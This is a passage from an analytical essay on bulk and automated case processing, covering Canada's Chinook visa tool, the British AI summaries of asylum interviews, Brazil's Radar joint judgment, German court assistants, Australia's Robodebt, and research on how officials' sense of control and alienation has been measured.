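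The approach works less well for someone whose file the officer never opened but whose circumstances fit a stock sentence. The reasons look adequate, and the court presumes that the officer read everything. The applicant might have lost anyway, but might also, like Dorn, have had a document on page 212 that could have changed the decision. A judge could notice the omission only if the applicant went to court and pointed to the document, and going to court costs money.

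### What the deleted material would have shown

Mehrara's lawyers also argued that the court could not properly review the decision without the material Chinook had displayed to the officer, but by then none of it remained.

| Material | What happens to it | What a court can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Application and supporting documents | Kept in GCMS | What the officer could have read |
| Final reasons | Kept in GCMS | How the officer justified the refusal |
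| Risk indicators and flag words | Copied to GCMS, or "N/A" if there were none | Which warnings appeared |
| Working notes | Deleted | Nothing about the officer's earlier thoughts |
| The spreadsheet as displayed | Deleted | Nothing about what stood out or which applicants appeared together |
| Documents the officer opened | Chinook does not record this | Nothing |

Battista decided that the court did not need the missing items in this case. Working notes record passing thoughts, and he considered them marginally relevant at most, because a court reviews an official's final reasons. Everything else in the spreadsheet was also in GCMS. He stressed that Chinook, at least in its current form, did not bring in outside information or recharacterise the evidence.

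The critics still have a point about the working notes. Suppose an officer wrote "convincing study plan" in the morning and refused the application in the afternoon with a stock sentence about an unconvincing plan. The morning note would not be a reason for the decision, but it would be good evidence that something had gone wrong. With the notes gone, a court cannot check for such a reversal. It also can't compare an assistant's summary with the documents behind it unless someone has copied that summary into GCMS.

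IRCC defends deleting the spreadsheets on privacy grounds. Each one contains many people's details, so the department would have to redact most of it before giving it to one applicant's lawyer. IRCC could avoid this by saving each applicant's row separately. But even a complete set of spreadsheets would not show whether an officer had opened the study plan, which is the lawyers' main worry, so IRCC would need a log of the documents officers open.

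Battista ended by warning that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", particularly where an application carries a risk indicator. According to *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, the judgment entitles applicants to know "not much at all" about the technology.

### Britain's AI summaries

Unlike Chinook, which mainly rearranges facts from the file, the British tool Asylum Case Summarisation writes new text. It uses a large language model to condense transcripts of asylum interviews, which can exceed 50 pages, into a short document for the official who will decide the claim. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the department tried the tool in two decision-making units in 2024, in two eight-week phases. In the first phase, 60 officials used summaries and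 15 did not. In the second, 45 used them and 15 did not. The officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

Officials with summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review transcripts, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because the Home Office chose the units based on availability and officials reported their own times. A second tool, which searches the department's guidance on conditions in different countries, saved a further 37 minutes per case in a separate pilot.

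#### Where the 23 minutes came from

Officials have to read all the evidence before they decide a claim, as the minister Alex Norris told Parliament in *Asylum* (2026), so it is not obvious how a summary can save a third of the time they spend on a transcript. Several interviewees described the summary as a refresher, and it may well help officials read faster when they return to a case weeks after the interview. They may also have skimmed the transcript. The pilot recorded how long officials took but not how much they read, so its results can't show whether they were better prepared or read less thoroughly.

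The Home Office also had specialists review a sample of decisions, and similar proportions passed in both groups. This is somewhat reassuring, but technical specialists had already checked the summaries and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete before any official could use them. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about what officials do with a bad summary.

#### What officials thought of the summaries

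Only 26 officials, 43% of those who had used the tool, answered the survey after the first phase. About 20 of them said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, and 17 wanted to keep using it. But only 11 thought it gave them the right amount of information, and six were not fully confident in what it contained. The Home Office left out the second survey's results because only six people replied.

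Some interviewees complained that the summary did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot simple, so an official who doubted a sentence had to search 50 pages for its source. A few officials said this cancelled out much of the time saved. Page references would let officials use the summary to find passages in the transcript, and would probably make them less likely to read the summary instead of the transcript.

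#### After the pilot

The Home Office began using the summary tool in late April 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published that October, reports that specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and that the error rate was higher than in the pilot. Open Rights Group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, but it took its figures from ministers' answers and freedom of information requests. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 45 of the 203 summaries checked, or 22%, failed. If the Home Office picked those summaries at random, the true failure rate is probably between 17 and 28%.

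The comparison with the pilot's 9% is rough because the department has not published the form its checkers use and may have changed what counts as a failure. The larger change is that faulty summaries, which specialists caught first in the pilot, almost always go straight to the official in ordinary use. The official is the only person likely to notice the fault, and can do so only by reading the transcript closely.

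Illingworth's claim that the summary is what the decision-maker "actually reads" goes further than the evidence. The Home Office says caseworkers use the tools only to help them find their way around interview records and policy. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays that the borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while planning next year's inspections. An inspector with access to case files could find out how much of each transcript officials read.

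The reasoning in Mehrara's case would apply poorly to this tool. Battista could treat the spreadsheets as irrelevant because Chinook only organised what was already on file. A legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group and reported by EIN stresses that the British tools create new text for the official to consider. If a summary leaves out an arrest or changes its date, the transcript alone will not show what the official read. A court would also need the summary, but according to Open Rights Group, claimants are not told that one exists.

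### What applicants and officials report

In Canada, the applicants' side of the process is better documented than the officers'. Das and colleagues compared IRCC's impact assessment for the triage model with discussions on Reddit, where applicants pooled their results to try to work out why an application had stalled or failed, and built theories about criteria they couldn't see. The official assessment presented the system as transparent and its effects as limited, and largely left out the burden of waiting without knowing why. People who post on Reddit are not a representative sample, and their posts are evidence of how a refusal feels to the person who receives it, but not of whether an officer read the file.

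Haghshenas complained that he had not received the officer's notes with his refusal letter, and the court replied that he should have asked for them. IRCC now encloses officers' decision notes with refusal letters, according to its *Explaining application refusals* (2025). This makes refusals a little less opaque, though the notes may consist of the same stock sentences.

There seems to be no published interview study of Canadian officers who use Chinook. The public information comes mostly from litigation and from the department. Daponte spoke as a manager and one of the tool's creators. The officer who refused Mehrara's application said under cross-examination that she did not know what Chinook's risk indicators were. She may have only partly understood the system she worked with, which would fit Seeman's idea of meaninglessness. She may just as easily never have come across a risk indicator,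 and her answer alone is not enough to tell which.

The British Home Office interviewed 11 users of the summary tool and 10 users of the policy search tool, and concluded that users of the summaries felt no loss of autonomy. None of the 11 thought that a summary had influenced a decision, or that it could. This is some of the most direct evidence available on whether officials feel in control when they work from condensed files, and it counts against the idea that such tools make them feel powerless. However, the interviewees were few and were speaking to their own employer about a trial that lasted a few weeks, so the finding may not hold for someone who has worked this way for years.

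Officials' own accounts are much weaker evidence of actual influence, which people often fail to notice. The American judges whose asylum decisions shifted with the previous case presumably did not notice it either. To measure influence, the Home Office could give officials the same transcript with summaries that differ in one important detail, then compare their decisions.

Melwani, who has interviewed refugees for a human rights law firm, also argues that summaries further distance officials from applicants. Torture survivors often tell their stories in fragments, and he considers working through these accounts part of an official's moral duty. A summary might also replace "fled" with "left" and make an escape sound less urgent. His examples of such changes are hypothetical. He also reads the survey as showing that more than half of officials suspected the summaries contained too little,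 but some of them may have found the summaries too long.

Melwani concedes that the tools might protect caseworkers from burnout and from the distress of reading about violence all day. A less exhausted official may give the next claimant more attention. He asks whether managers will let officials use the time they save to read difficult claims more closely or will expect them to clear more cases. The pilots did not cover that question.

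## One decision applied to many cases

Marsh's agency has already drawn a conclusion about the whole group, however closely she reads Dorn's file. In this most extreme form of bulk processing, someone settles a question once, software finds the other cases that seem to raise it, and the same result or text goes into all of them. A Brazilian court did this with a few hundred appeals in 2018. German courts have tried software that helps judges reuse text, but the judges still decide each case. Australia's Robodebt scheme applied one calculation to hundreds of thousands of people and mostly left them to find the mistakes.

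### A session in Minas Gerais

On 7 November 2018, the Eighth Civil Chamber of the state court of Minas Gerais, in south-eastern Brazil, decided a large batch of appeals together. In *A racionalização procedimental como instrumento de melhoria da gestão judiciária*, Vilela, the court's First Vice-President, calls it the first joint and simultaneous judgment of its kind and says that it disposed of "some hundreds" of cases in under a second. The usual figure is 280, which *Inteligência artificial no Judiciário* (Cassemiro, Lopes and Pereira) and *A (in)constitucionalidade da aplicação da inteligência artificial no processo decisório* (Mattar and Martins, 2020) both take from the court's own announcements. Cassemiro and colleagues say the session took a few minutes.

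At 280 cases in a second, each appeal would have had less than four milliseconds, and even five minutes would allow only about one second each. Nobody can judge an appeal that fast, but these times cover only the last step. In a Brazilian appeal court, one judge normally prepares an opinion before the session and the others vote on it. What matters is the work that came before the vote, which went roughly as follows:

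1. Brazil's two highest courts had already ruled on the legal questions.
2. A search program called Radar found appeals in Minas Gerais that raised those questions.
3. Judges of the chamber wrote a standard opinion applying the rulings.
4. The court's case management system, Themis, copied the opinion into each case.

The appeals concerned two questions. The first was whether public prosecutors may sue for medicine or treatment on behalf of named patients. The Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for most federal law, had ruled that they may. The second was what a public body owes workers it hired on temporary contracts in breach of the constitution. The Supreme Federal Court had ruled that it owes them only their wages for the time worked and their deposits in a severance fund.

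Higher courts had therefore taken away most of the Minas Gerais judges' discretion on the law before anyone opened Radar, as they would have done in a court that ran on paper. The judges still had to establish that each appeal raised one of the two questions and that the answer settled the appeal. Vilela's account does not mention anyone checking this case by case or give the number of files the judges or their staff opened.

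### How Radar finds similar appeals

Radar starts from a search that a person composes, whereas KAIROS clusters court filings by their wording. *Inteligência artificial e decisão judicial* (Carneiro and Santos, 2021), a student thesis based partly on the court's technical documents, describes a search bar where the user types a few words and can narrow the results by document type, judge or period. A minus sign excludes a word, and quotation marks require an exact phrase. Radar then lists cases in order of relevance, each with its number, class, date and status, and a link to the parties and documents.

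The program is built on the search engine Elasticsearch. By default, Elasticsearch gives more weight to rare words, much like the word counts described earlier, and each repetition of a word adds less to a document's score than the one before. In a document of average length, ten mentions of a word add only about twice as much as one. The program returns a ranked list, so a person still has to decide how far down the list cases stop being similar.

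Staats and Morais (2020), in *O programa RADAR como auxílio na resolução das demandas repetitivas*, classify Radar as supervised machine learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled. But they describe a user setting keywords and parameters, which sounds more like an ordinary text search. They also describe a feature closer to automatic matching. When a judge opens a case in Themis, an alert shows whether it resembles other cases or any of 1,587 legal questions that the two highest courts or the state court have marked as recurring. This alert may not have existed in 2018, because Vilela lists finding the applicable precedent among Radar's future functions. People probably matched the cases to the precedent themselves for the November session.

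Staats and Morais report that the index covered 5,463,598 cases but only about 1.5 million documents. Even if every document belonged to a different case, about 72% of the cases had no text to search, leaving only short entries such as the class of case and the names of the parties.

A text search can also match cases that a ruling doesn't cover. Suppose a town employs Ana for six years on one temporary contract after another, and employs Bruno on a single three-month contract after a flood. Both sue for severance deposits, and both files contain phrases like "temporary contract" and "exceptional public interest". The Supreme Federal Court's ruling helps Ana if her contracts breached the constitution, but it does not cover Bruno if his contract was a proper response to an emergency. Radar could rank the two files next to each other, and someone would have to read about the flood to tell them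 apart.

Missing a matching appeal does less harm than including one that doesn't match. If Radar misses Ana's appeal, she waits longer and a judge decides her case in the ordinary way. If it wrongly includes Bruno's, he may get an opinion about somebody else's situation. A careful user would therefore search narrowly and accept that some matching cases will stay in the ordinary queue.

### What Brazilian law allows

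Brazil had 78.7 million pending court cases in 2018, according to figures Vilela cites, and many repeated the same dispute. The Code of Civil Procedure that took effect in 2016 gives courts two main ways to settle a repeated question once and apply the answer to the cases that raise it.

One procedure, under Article 1,036, is for the highest courts. When many appeals raise the same question of law, the president or vice-president of a lower court picks two or more that represent the dispute and sends them to the higher court. Other cases on the question in that state or region wait. The higher court decides the chosen appeals, and the lower courts then apply its ruling to the rest. Both rulings behind the Minas Gerais session belong to this system for recurring questions.

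The other, known by its Portuguese initials, IRDR, lets a state or regional court do something similar within its own territory. Article 976 requires both that repeated cases already involve the same question "solely of law" and that there is a risk of conflicting decisions treating people unequally. A judge, a party, a prosecutor or a public defender can ask for the procedure. The court may hear other interested people and organisations, and it should finish within a year. Its answer binds the judges in its territory in pending and later cases.

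Drawing on the Brazilian jurist Humberto Theodoro Júnior, Staats and Morais explain that in an IRDR the court answers the common question in a model proceeding and leaves whatever is particular to each case to the judge who has that case. For this procedure, the court's precedents unit also uses Radar to search for disputes that are multiplying, or that different judges are deciding differently, and alerts the judge in charge of a suitable case.

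The "solely of law" requirement would rule out what Marsh's agency does. Whether prosecutors can sue for a patient's medicine has the same answer for every patient, but whether people with back injuries can do seated work depends on how long each of them can sit. The agency made a finding of fact about forty-one people and treated it like a point of law. A Brazilian court could use an IRDR to decide how the rules treat a combination of physical and mental conditions, but it would still have to find out what is wrong with Dorn.

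### How a party can show that a case differs

Lawyers distinguish a case from an earlier ruling by showing that the ruling does not govern it, because some fact or question that mattered in the ruling is different. Brazil's code provides for this at three points.

The earliest opportunity comes while cases are waiting for a higher court to rule. The judge has to tell the parties that their case is on hold, and under Article 1,037 a party who thinks their case raises a different question can ask for it to continue. The other side has five days to respond. If the judge agrees, the case goes ahead. If not, the party can appeal.

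The next protection, Article 489, applies to the decision itself. It treats a decision as unreasoned if it cites a precedent without identifying its grounds and showing that the case fits them. A decision that refuses to follow a precedent a party has relied on is also unreasoned, unless the judge shows that the case is different or that the precedent no longer holds. A standard opinion can satisfy this rule. "The town hired this worker on a temporary contract that breached the constitution" might be true, and sufficient, in a hundred cases, but somebody has to know that it is true in each one.

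Finally, a party can file a motion for clarification when a decision leaves something out. Suppose a town appeals an order to supply a drug, arguing that the prosecutor had no right to sue and that the patient doesn't need the drug. The standard opinion covers only the first argument. If the chamber copied it in and closed the case, the town could file a motion because the decision didn't address its second argument.

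For the appeals in the November session, the first route no longer mattered much because the highest courts had already ruled. The other two require a lawyer to read the decision, notice the mismatch and act within a few days. That may be reasonable to expect of a town with a legal department, but it is a lot to ask of someone like Bruno, who may not know that a search had put his appeal in a group.

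### Two readings of the session

Vilela sees the session as the code working as intended. People with the same legal problem got the same answer, and got it sooner. On this view, machines should take over repetitive work and leave human judgment for cases that don't repeat or whose legal interpretation needs revising. Vilela calls the old method of stating the law one case at a time *tacanho* (narrow or small-minded).

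The proposed division of labour has considerable merit. Once the highest court has ruled that prosecutors may sue for a patient's medicine, a judge who reconsiders the point in the two-hundredth appeal only delays the patient's treatment. The answer also came from the court, not the software. But the proposal assumes that someone has already identified the repetitive cases. If a keyword search does that, people exercise judgment only in the cases the search happened to leave out, and Bruno's would not be among them.

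Mattar and Martins argue that the session breached the constitution. In their view, the machine judged individual claims as a group, without close study of the files, although judges may not delegate their power to decide. They add that the constitution requires reasons for every judgment, and that a computer cannot give reasons because it calculates without understanding.

This last argument conflicts with their own description of Radar, in which a judge writes the reasons in a standard opinion and the computer copies them. Their claim that nobody studied the files is stronger, because a judge's reason for deciding one appeal does not justify the decision in another until someone checks that it applies. Their evidence that nobody did so is the court's website and an article by Vilela, whose account of the session does not settle the question. They may be right, but they inferred it from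 the speed of the decisions and the uniform text.

Carneiro and Santos are more favourable, stressing that Radar cannot decide anything alone and that a judge can adapt earlier reasoning to the case at hand. The links to the full documents support this view, because anyone who doubted a match could have opened the file. But these points describe only what the tool permits, and a judge in a hurry could just as easily have accepted the list.

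Records that the court probably has, or could have kept, would go a long way towards settling the matter.

| Evidence | If judges checked the cases | If they approved the group unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that Radar found but the judges removed | At least a few, with reasons | None, or no record |
| Log of opened documents | Someone opened every file before the vote | Many files stayed closed |
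| The published opinions | Each answers all the arguments in its appeal | Some leave arguments unanswered |
| Later motions and appeals | Few succeed because of a mismatch | More succeed than after ordinary decisions |

The easiest place to start would be the published opinions. If 14 of the 280 appeals (5%) did not belong in the group, a reviewer who compared a random sample of 60 opinions with their files would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one of them. The reviewer could also check the outcomes. If the ruling is that prosecutors may sue, a prosecutor's appeal succeeds when the lower judge had said the prosecutor could not sue, and a town's appeal on the same point fails when the lower judge had said the prosecutor could. If the batch contained both kinds of appeal, either someone sorted them or some of the results were wrong.

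Until somebody does this, the best-supported view is mixed. The judges had a lawful reason to treat the legal questions as settled, but no published evidence shows that they checked whether each appeal belonged in the group. Like Marsh, they had actual power over every case whether or not they checked. If they checked, they only saved themselves some typing, but if they did not, they left that power unused.

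The judges' feelings about the work are undocumented. Vilela expects technology to benefit the physical and mental health of judges and staff, but offers no data. The judge who wrote the standard opinion had at least worked out the reasoning used in all the cases, and so was in a better position than Marsh, who only confirms a conclusion reached elsewhere. Colleagues who voted for the text and staff who assembled the list may have felt less connected to the work.

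It is also unclear how often the court has repeated the exercise. Estadão's *Pandemia, Judiciário e o pulo do sapo*, published during the COVID-19 pandemic, credits Radar with making collective virtual judgments possible. The 2018 session took place before Brazil adopted national rules on AI in the courts in 2020. Stricter rules replaced them in 2025.

### German tools for diesel and flight claims

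German judges have faced similarly large numbers of claims, with weaker legal tools for settling them together. After Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had cheated on emissions tests, owners of diesel cars sued manufacturers in very large numbers, and thousands of appeals reached the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart. The local court in Frankfurt, whose district includes the country's busiest airport, receives many thousands of claims from passengers over delayed and cancelled flights.

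Each court worked with the technology company IBM on an assistant that helps judges but does not decide who wins. Stuttgart's assistant, OLGA, searches the documents in diesel appeals for features such as the engine type and sorts the cases by them, so a judge can take similar appeals together and reuse the passages that fit. Frankfurt's assistant, Frauke, picks out details such as the flight number and the length of the delay and helps the judge put together a judgment from passages that the court's judges have written before.

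Flight claims suit this treatment unusually well. Under European Union rules, a passenger who arrives at least three hours late is generally owed a fixed sum of 250 to 600 euros, depending mainly on the distance, unless extraordinary circumstances caused the delay. If a hundred passengers sue over the same flight, the delay and its cause are the same for all of them. These claimants therefore share facts as well as law, while the Brazilian procedure covers only shared questions of law. Even so, one passenger may have missed check-in, and another may already have accepted a voucher instead of money.

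Judges mostly complain that such cases are monotonous. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of AI in the courts of Brazil, China and the United States, quotes IBM's account of judges who spend hours on files of hundreds of pages that "differ in only a few case-specific features" and then "repeatedly write almost identical judgments". IBM also says that its tools free judges for complex issues and that some have cut processing time by more than half. IBM sells these systems, so the time savings need independent confirmation, but its description of the work is believable. Isabela Ferrari, a federal judge in Brazil, endorses it and adds that judges also have administrative work that outsiders rarely see.

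If that is how the work feels, automation does not always cause alienation. A judge who types the same judgment for the eightieth time already experiences what Seeman called self-estrangement, in which the work is not rewarding in itself. Software that does the typing could relieve this, or it could leave the judge with nothing to do except approve, as happened to officials at the Dutch grants office. Which happens probably depends on whether the judge spends the time saved on harder cases or on more diesel cases.

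The other concern is judges' independence. Germany's constitution makes judges independent and subject only to the law, and the presidents of the country's highest regional courts said in 2022 that software may assist judges but a human must make the decision. OLGA and Frauke formally respect this, since a judge can ignore the groups and rewrite the text. But judges would still face a subtler pressure to conform, because if most colleagues use the same passage on a disputed point, a judge who disagrees has to write a new one and will finish fewer cases.

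The texts that judges reuse also differ in legal force. The code requires a Brazilian judge to apply a binding ruling to a matching appeal, whereas a passage in Frauke carries only the authority of its reasoning. Since late 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice has been able to pick a leading case and answer its legal questions even if the parties settle, which companies had often done to avoid an unfavourable precedent. Lower courts can pause similar cases while they wait. The answer guides them but doesn't formally bind them, so each judge still has to decide whether to accept the reasoning and check that it fits the case.

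### Robodebt

In Brazil and Germany, a judge at least put their name to each result, but Australia's Robodebt scheme nearly removed the official. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to claim back welfare payments from people who had supposedly earned more than they reported. A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported on the scheme in July 2023.

People on Australian benefits report their income every two weeks, and the payment falls as their earnings rise. The tax office has yearly figures from employers. Robodebt compared the two. If the figures differed and the person did not supply better evidence, the system divided the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights it covered, as if the person had earned the same amount in each.

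Suppose a simplified benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, when she earns nothing. Her yearly income is $26,000. The employer's record does not show when she stopped working, so averaging counts her as earning $1,000 in every fortnight.

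| | What happened | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on the benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit she received per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Apparent overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

She reported her income truthfully and was paid the right amount, but she appears to owe $5,850. Averaging is accurate only for people whose earnings hardly change. Many people claim benefits because their work is irregular or has stopped, so averaging was least reliable for the people it was used on.

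The government had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. In the older process, a mismatch led an officer to investigate, and the officer could ask the employer for payslips before deciding whether there was a debt. Under Robodebt, the department instead wrote to the person, asking for an explanation and sometimes for payslips several years old. If the person didn't reply adequately, the calculation stood. The same change removed the human check and shifted the burden of proof, because the claimant now had to do the officer's former job.

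The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week at the height of the scheme. At one hour per case, the weekly load would have required more than 500 full-time officers. The scheme could process that many only because officers did not examine most cases. In 2020 the government agreed to repay about A$720 million that it had collected on some 470,000 debts.

The royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Lawyers in the department responsible for welfare policy had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow debts to be calculated this way. Under Brazil's procedure, a court hears argument on the common question in public before anyone applies the answer, whereas under Robodebt the government applied its answer hundreds of thousands of times before a court ruled on it. The government stopped relying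 on averages alone only in November 2019, days before it conceded a test case.

Staff who dealt with the debts also saw the problem. Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, told the commission she had written to the head of her department in early 2017 to explain that the system was producing debts people did not owe. She knew the purpose of the older checks and could describe exactly what had gone wrong without them. Officers like her could correct a debt when someone came forward with payslips but could not stop the system from sending more notices.

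Taylor's evidence is one officer's testimony, and the commission did not survey her colleagues to see how many felt the same. Still, it shows the difference between power and understanding unusually clearly. She understood what the system was doing and could predict the result, so her work was not meaningless in Seeman's sense, but she lacked the power to change it. The scheme ran for more than two and a half years after her warning.

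## How alienation and felt control have been measured

A survey of Colleen Taylor's colleagues could have shown how many of them felt as powerless over Robodebt as she did. Suitable survey questions have existed since 2012, and psychologists can measure felt control in laboratory experiments. Researchers have seldom used either method with people who decide benefit or visa claims, so most of the evidence comes from therapists, judges and volunteers who pressed keys in experiments.

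### The policy alienation scale

The best-known questionnaire is the policy alienation scale, which covers powerlessness and meaninglessness. Tummers (2012), in *Policy alienation of public professionals*, defines policy alienation as a psychological disconnection from a policy that a professional has to carry out with clients. He divides it into five parts:

- Strategic powerlessness is a perceived lack of influence over the content of the policy, such as its laws and rules.
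- Tactical powerlessness is a perceived lack of influence over how one's own organisation carries the policy out.
- Operational powerlessness is a perceived lack of influence while applying the policy to a particular client.
- Societal meaninglessness is the belief that the policy does not serve its public goals.
- Client meaninglessness is the belief that applying the policy does not help one's own clients.

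Respondents rate 23 statements from 1 to 5. One statement about operational powerlessness compares working with the policy to "a harness in which I cannot easily move". Others, such as "I can make my own judgments" and "The policy is contributing to the welfare of my clients", are scored in reverse. Researchers replace "the policy" with the name of whatever they are studying.

Tummers tested the scale on Dutch psychologists, psychotherapists and psychiatrists, whose government had begun paying a standard rate for each disorder instead of paying for each session. This somewhat resembled bulk processing, because the price was now the same for every patient with the same diagnosis. Tummers invited 1,800 professionals and 478 took part. Those who declined mostly said they did not work with the new system.

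#### Checking that the scale works

Twenty-one experts helped to choose the statements. Tummers then used factor analysis, which finds sets of statements that people tend to answer alike. After he had dropped three that fitted poorly, the statements about powerlessness fell into the three sets he expected. He also checked whether the statements in each set belonged together, using a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. In its simplest form it is

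α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

where k is the number of statements and r̄ is the average correlation between them. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. The six statements on operational powerlessness reached 0.82, which implies an average correlation of about 0.43. People who agreed with one of them tended to agree with the others, but the statements were not simply rewordings of each other.

The average score for policy alienation was 3.82 out of 5. Client meaninglessness was highest, at 4.28, and operational powerlessness was lowest, at 3.48. These professionals felt constrained, but they felt more strongly that the payment system did not benefit their patients.

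Policy alienation correlated at −0.59 with willingness to support the change but only −0.18 with job satisfaction, so it accounts for about 35% of the variation in willingness and 3% of the variation in satisfaction. A therapist could apparently strongly dislike the payment system and still like the job. Meaninglessness was more closely related to unwillingness than powerlessness was, which suggests that people resist a policy they consider pointless more than one they could not influence.

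Respondents answered all the questions at one time, so the correlations do not establish what caused what. A therapist who had already decided to resist the system might have justified that decision by describing the system as useless. Tummers also used the same answers to choose the final statements and to test them, which can make a scale look better than it is. He recommended repeating the survey and trying the scale on other policies.

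#### Which answers a bulk system could change

Suppose Marsh completed the questionnaire about the disability benefit rules, once before her agency introduced grouping and once afterwards.

| Part of the scale | Would grouping change her answers? |
|---|---|
| Strategic powerlessness | Probably not, because the legislature still writes the rules |
| Tactical powerlessness | Yes, if managers introduced the program without asking staff |
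| Operational powerlessness | Yes, if she finds it harder to make her own judgments or adapt to a claimant's needs |
| Societal meaninglessness | Perhaps, and it could fall if she values quicker decisions |
| Client meaninglessness | Yes, in either direction, since claimants might get faster answers that suit them less well |

A researcher who reported only the overall score could miss a change in operational powerlessness. The score gives equal weight to powerlessness and meaninglessness, and powerlessness is the average of its three parts. If Marsh's operational powerlessness rose by a full point and nothing else changed, her overall score would rise by a sixth of a point.

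The scale also measures attitudes to a policy, whereas grouping cases changes how people work. Marsh may believe firmly in disability benefits but hate the screen she uses to award them. Researchers measure this second attitude as work alienation. Tummers, Bekkers and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Work Alienation and Policy Alienation on Behavior*, surveyed 790 people and found that work alienation went with less effort and a stronger intention to leave, while policy alienation went with less support for the policy. An agency that wants to know the effect of grouping cases should therefore measure both.

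Some officials are sceptical of every reform. *Developing a short measure* describes a 26-item scale for this attitude, called general policy alienation, and an effort to shorten it. Measuring the attitude before a new system is introduced would help to distinguish officials whom the system alienated from those who were already sceptical of reform.

None of the scale's 23 statements is about how much contact officials have with the people whose cases they decide. An agency could replace all its interviews with summaries, and the scores would reflect the lost contact only if officials felt less able to help claimants or to use their own judgment.

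### Whether digital tools curtail or enable discretion

Researchers have argued for decades about whether officials are right to feel constrained by computers. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government* (2015), Aurélien Buffat distinguished two positions. According to the curtailment thesis, digital systems shift discretion from officials to managers and designers, much as Bovens and Zouridis described. According to the enablement thesis, technology is only one influence on discretion, alongside the organisation and the nature of the work, and it gives both officials and citizens new resources.

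Peter André Busch and Helle Zinner Henriksen reviewed 44 articles on the subject in *Digital discretion* (2018). They concluded that digital tools tend to strengthen ethical and democratic values, such as treating people equally, but can weaken professional judgment and relationships with clients. They were most cautious about work that depends on professional skill or personal contact. This fits the experience of the Dutch student grants office, which stopped making arbitrary awards as it automated but also lost personal contact with students.

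Both theses can be true of the same office. Marsh's screen discourages her from reading page 212, but it could also show her an insurance record she once had to request from a colleague. Asking how a particular tool affected a particular decision is therefore more useful than asking whether "technology" reduces discretion.

### What recent surveys add

Surveys since 2025 of officials who decide cases with AI seem to be few and small. The British Home Office's finding that users of interview summaries felt no loss of autonomy comes from 11 interviews. In Colorado, eight officials who decide unemployment claims tried an AI tool that drafts questions to claimants. All eight found it useful, and six said they would use it regularly (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*). Nobody asked these eight whether they felt powerless or whether the work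 had lost its meaning.

*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 300 adult members of the public in China each read one of three versions of a story about a bad legal decision. In the first, AI only searched for documents. In the second, it made a recommendation that a human reviewer could reject. In the third, the reviewer mainly checked for procedural errors before confirming. Readers rated the reviewer's control at 5.07 out of 7 in the first version, 3.94 in the second and 3.32 in the third. They rated the reviewer's responsibility at 5.56, 4.44 and 3.87, respectively.

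The ratings of control partly measure reading comprehension, because the stories stated how much the reviewer could do. The ratings of responsibility are more informative. Readers in the third group blamed the reviewer less, even though the reviewer had still confirmed the recommendation. If Marsh's colleagues reason the same way, they may feel less responsible for a grouped refusal than for one they worked out themselves. But these readers were judging a fictional stranger, and people may judge their own work differently.

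### Measuring felt control in milliseconds

Psychologists distrust direct questions about control because people may give the answer that seems sensible, so they often use an indirect measure called intentional binding. It relies on people's tendency to perceive a deliberate action and its effect as closer together in time than they were.

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, discovered this with nine people and a clock whose hand made a full turn every 2.56 seconds. Participants pressed a key whenever they liked, heard a tone 250 milliseconds later, and reported where the clock hand had been at one of the two events. In other trials, a magnetic pulse to the brain made the participant's hand twitch involuntarily before the tone, or the machine only clicked. The researchers compared these reports with reports of each event on its own.

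| First event | How its perceived time shifted | How the tone's perceived time shifted | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate keypress | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 189 ms |
| Involuntary twitch | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | 308 ms |
| Click with no movement | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier | 249 ms |

The true gap was always 250 milliseconds. It seemed about a quarter shorter after a deliberate keypress and longer after a twitch.

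In a second experiment, the effect on the tone shrank from 97 milliseconds to 11 as the delay grew from 250 to 650 milliseconds. Dorn will receive his refusal days after Marsh confirms it, so binding cannot measure whether she feels she caused that outcome. At most, it could measure how she experiences clicking a button and seeing the screen respond.

#### Four levels of automation

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used the method in a task closer to automated casework. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA supervised a simulated aircraft and had to change course whenever another plane blocked the route. The computer did more of the work at each level:

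1. The participant chose a new heading, entered it and pressed a button to engage it.
2. The computer chose the heading, and the participant entered it and pressed the button.
3. The computer chose and entered the heading, and the participant only pressed the button.
4. The computer did everything and the participant watched.

After each manoeuvre, participants estimated the time between engaging the command and seeing a message with the result. The estimates grew longer with each increase in automation, which the researchers interpret as a gradual loss of felt control. Participants also rated how much they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3, and these ratings fell with each increase. Both effects were large, with automation accounting for 69% of the relevant variation in the time estimates and 79% in the ratings.

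Participants pressed the same button at the first three levels, so the differences between those levels must come from what happened before they pressed it. This is the most useful result for Marsh's case, because she confirms a refusal with the same click whether she or the agency did the reasoning. The experiment suggests that the click would feel different depending on who did.

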